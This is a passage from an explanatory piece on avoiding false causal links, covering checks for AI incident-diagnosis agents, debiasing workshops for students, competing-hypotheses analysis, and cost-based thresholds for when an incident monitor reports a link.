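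In this larger test, the data summary alone raised accuracy by 4.5 points, and the checks on reasoning alone by 4.1. Kim and colleagues' test of warnings was too small to reliably detect a gain of this size.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from avoiding false links. The checks that address them most directly are comparing the incident with normal behaviour, comparing the suspected service with others, and testing the connection. Other checks, such as looking at memory use or not assuming that a silent service is healthy, mainly help an agent find the real fault.

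On the 57 incidents, the share of investigations with an untested connection fell from 57.3% to 44.7%, but the error was still common. Misread measurements did not become less frequent. Every incident had a real fault to find, so the accuracy figures don't measure whether DiagGuard would help an agent recognise that two events are unrelated.

### Training people

People can learn to make similar comparisons. *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions* (Barberia, Blanco and colleagues, 2013) tested an 80-minute workshop for teenagers. The researchers strapped a small piece of ferrite to each student's wrist and claimed that it improved physical and mental performance. The students solved puzzles only while wearing it. They did physical exercises first without it and then with it, by which time they had warmed up. The researchers then explained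 why such tests prove nothing and how to make a fair comparison.

Thirty-one students rated two invented medicines after the workshop, and 29 rated them before it. One medicine was useless, because 75% of patients recovered with or without it. The untrained students gave it an average of 62 out of 100, and the trained students gave it 31. For the other medicine, which did work, the averages were 70 and 72. The workshop therefore made students better at telling the two apart, not just more sceptical.

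The workshop also changed how many patients the students chose to treat. Trained students gave the useless medicine to 56% of patients, compared with 75% for untrained students, so they saw more outcomes without it.

*A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* (Martínez, Matute and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results with 1,668 pupils in 40 Spanish schools. Six months later, some of the trained pupils, along with untrained pupils of a similar age, judged whether injections caused mutations in aliens. The benefit had fallen by about half, and the trained pupils could still recognise a real cause. An engineer given similar training might also need a refresher after six months.

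*A short educational intervention diminishes causal illusions and specific paranormal beliefs* questions how far the 2013 result applies elsewhere, because the workshop and the test were so similar. The alien task only partly answers this objection, since it changes the story but not the structure of the problem. According to *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions*, a version of the workshop for university students also worked in tasks where they observed cases without choosing who received the treatment. That is closer to what a monitor does when reading logs, although a real incident doesn't come with a list of comparable cases.

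An engineering team can create some of the missing cases, in which the supposed cause is absent. Matute and colleagues note that people often can't control how common an outcome is but can control how common its supposed cause is. A team that changes a service all day could pause changes during randomly chosen hours, then compare how often the service fails in hours with and without changes. This would delay some useful changes by a few hours.

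Intelligence agencies use a different method, the analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst lists several explanations, checks each piece of evidence against all of them, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. In Springfield, the login from Russia was consistent with both a hacker and a travelling contractor, so it should have carried little weight in choosing between them. The method would have helped only if somebody had listed a travelling contractor as a possible explanation.

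Trials of this method have had mixed results. In 2008, Paul Lehner and colleagues found that it reduced bias towards a first explanation only among people with no experience of intelligence analysis. In 2018, David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami compared analysts who had recently trained in the method with colleagues who had not. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. Listing explanations adds no evidence, and analysts can still weigh the evidence badly.

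### The cost of doubting too much

A monitor that dismisses every coincidence will miss attacks and cascading failures. It might treat a stolen password and an unusual download as unrelated while the attacker copies more files. In the flash-sale example, it might send one team to restart the database and another to repair the gateway, and neither would deal with the traffic.

Comparison groups often don't help with attacks, because attackers do not choose their targets at random and an incident may happen only once. Waiting can also do harm. Watching a rollout for another day to get better evidence does little harm if the suspected problem is a 5 ms delay, but a great deal if an intruder is deleting backups.

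The best threshold for reporting a link therefore depends on what each mistake costs. Consider again the monitor from the previous section that examines 10,000 co-timed pairs, of which 200 are causally linked. Suppose each false link wastes one hour of an engineer's time. The last three columns show the total cost of the monitor's mistakes, in hours, if each missed link costs 10, 50 or 100 hours:

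| Threshold | Missed links | False links | 10 hours each | 50 hours each | 100 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 170 | 98 | **1,798** | 8,598 | 17,098 |
| Balanced | 52 | 2,548 | 3,068 | **5,148** | 7,748 |
| Lenient | 30 | 3,920 | 4,220 | 5,420 | **6,920** |

The monitor distinguishes real links from coincidences equally well in all three rows, but the best threshold is different in each of the last three columns. The strict monitor is best if missed links do little harm, even though it misses 85% of them. If missed links do a lot of harm, following up thousands of coincidences is worthwhile.

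For a single pair, the monitor should report a possible link when its probability is greater than:

cost of a false link / (cost of a false link + cost of a missed link)

With the costs in the table, this gives thresholds of about 9%, 2% and 1%. A monitor that reports a link with a 2% chance of being real should make clear that the link is unlikely. At that probability, "The login may be worth checking" is a reasonable message, but "the login caused the failure" is probably a false link.

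The threshold should also depend on what the report triggers. If a mistaken report only makes an engineer read a log for an hour, a low threshold may be sensible. If it automatically locks a customer's account or removes a security patch, a false link might lose 200 hours. If a missed link loses 50 hours, the threshold would then be 80%. The same monitor could therefore flag a link for an engineer at 2% but act automatically only at 80%.

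Better evidence can reduce both missed and false links. If an additional check doubled the monitor's sensitivity (d′) from 1.29 to 2.58, the balanced threshold would produce about 20 missed links and 966 false ones. At 50 hours per missed link, the total time lost would fall from 5,148 hours to about 1,950. That saves about 19 minutes for each of the 10,000 pairs, so the check would be worthwhile if it took less time than that per pair.
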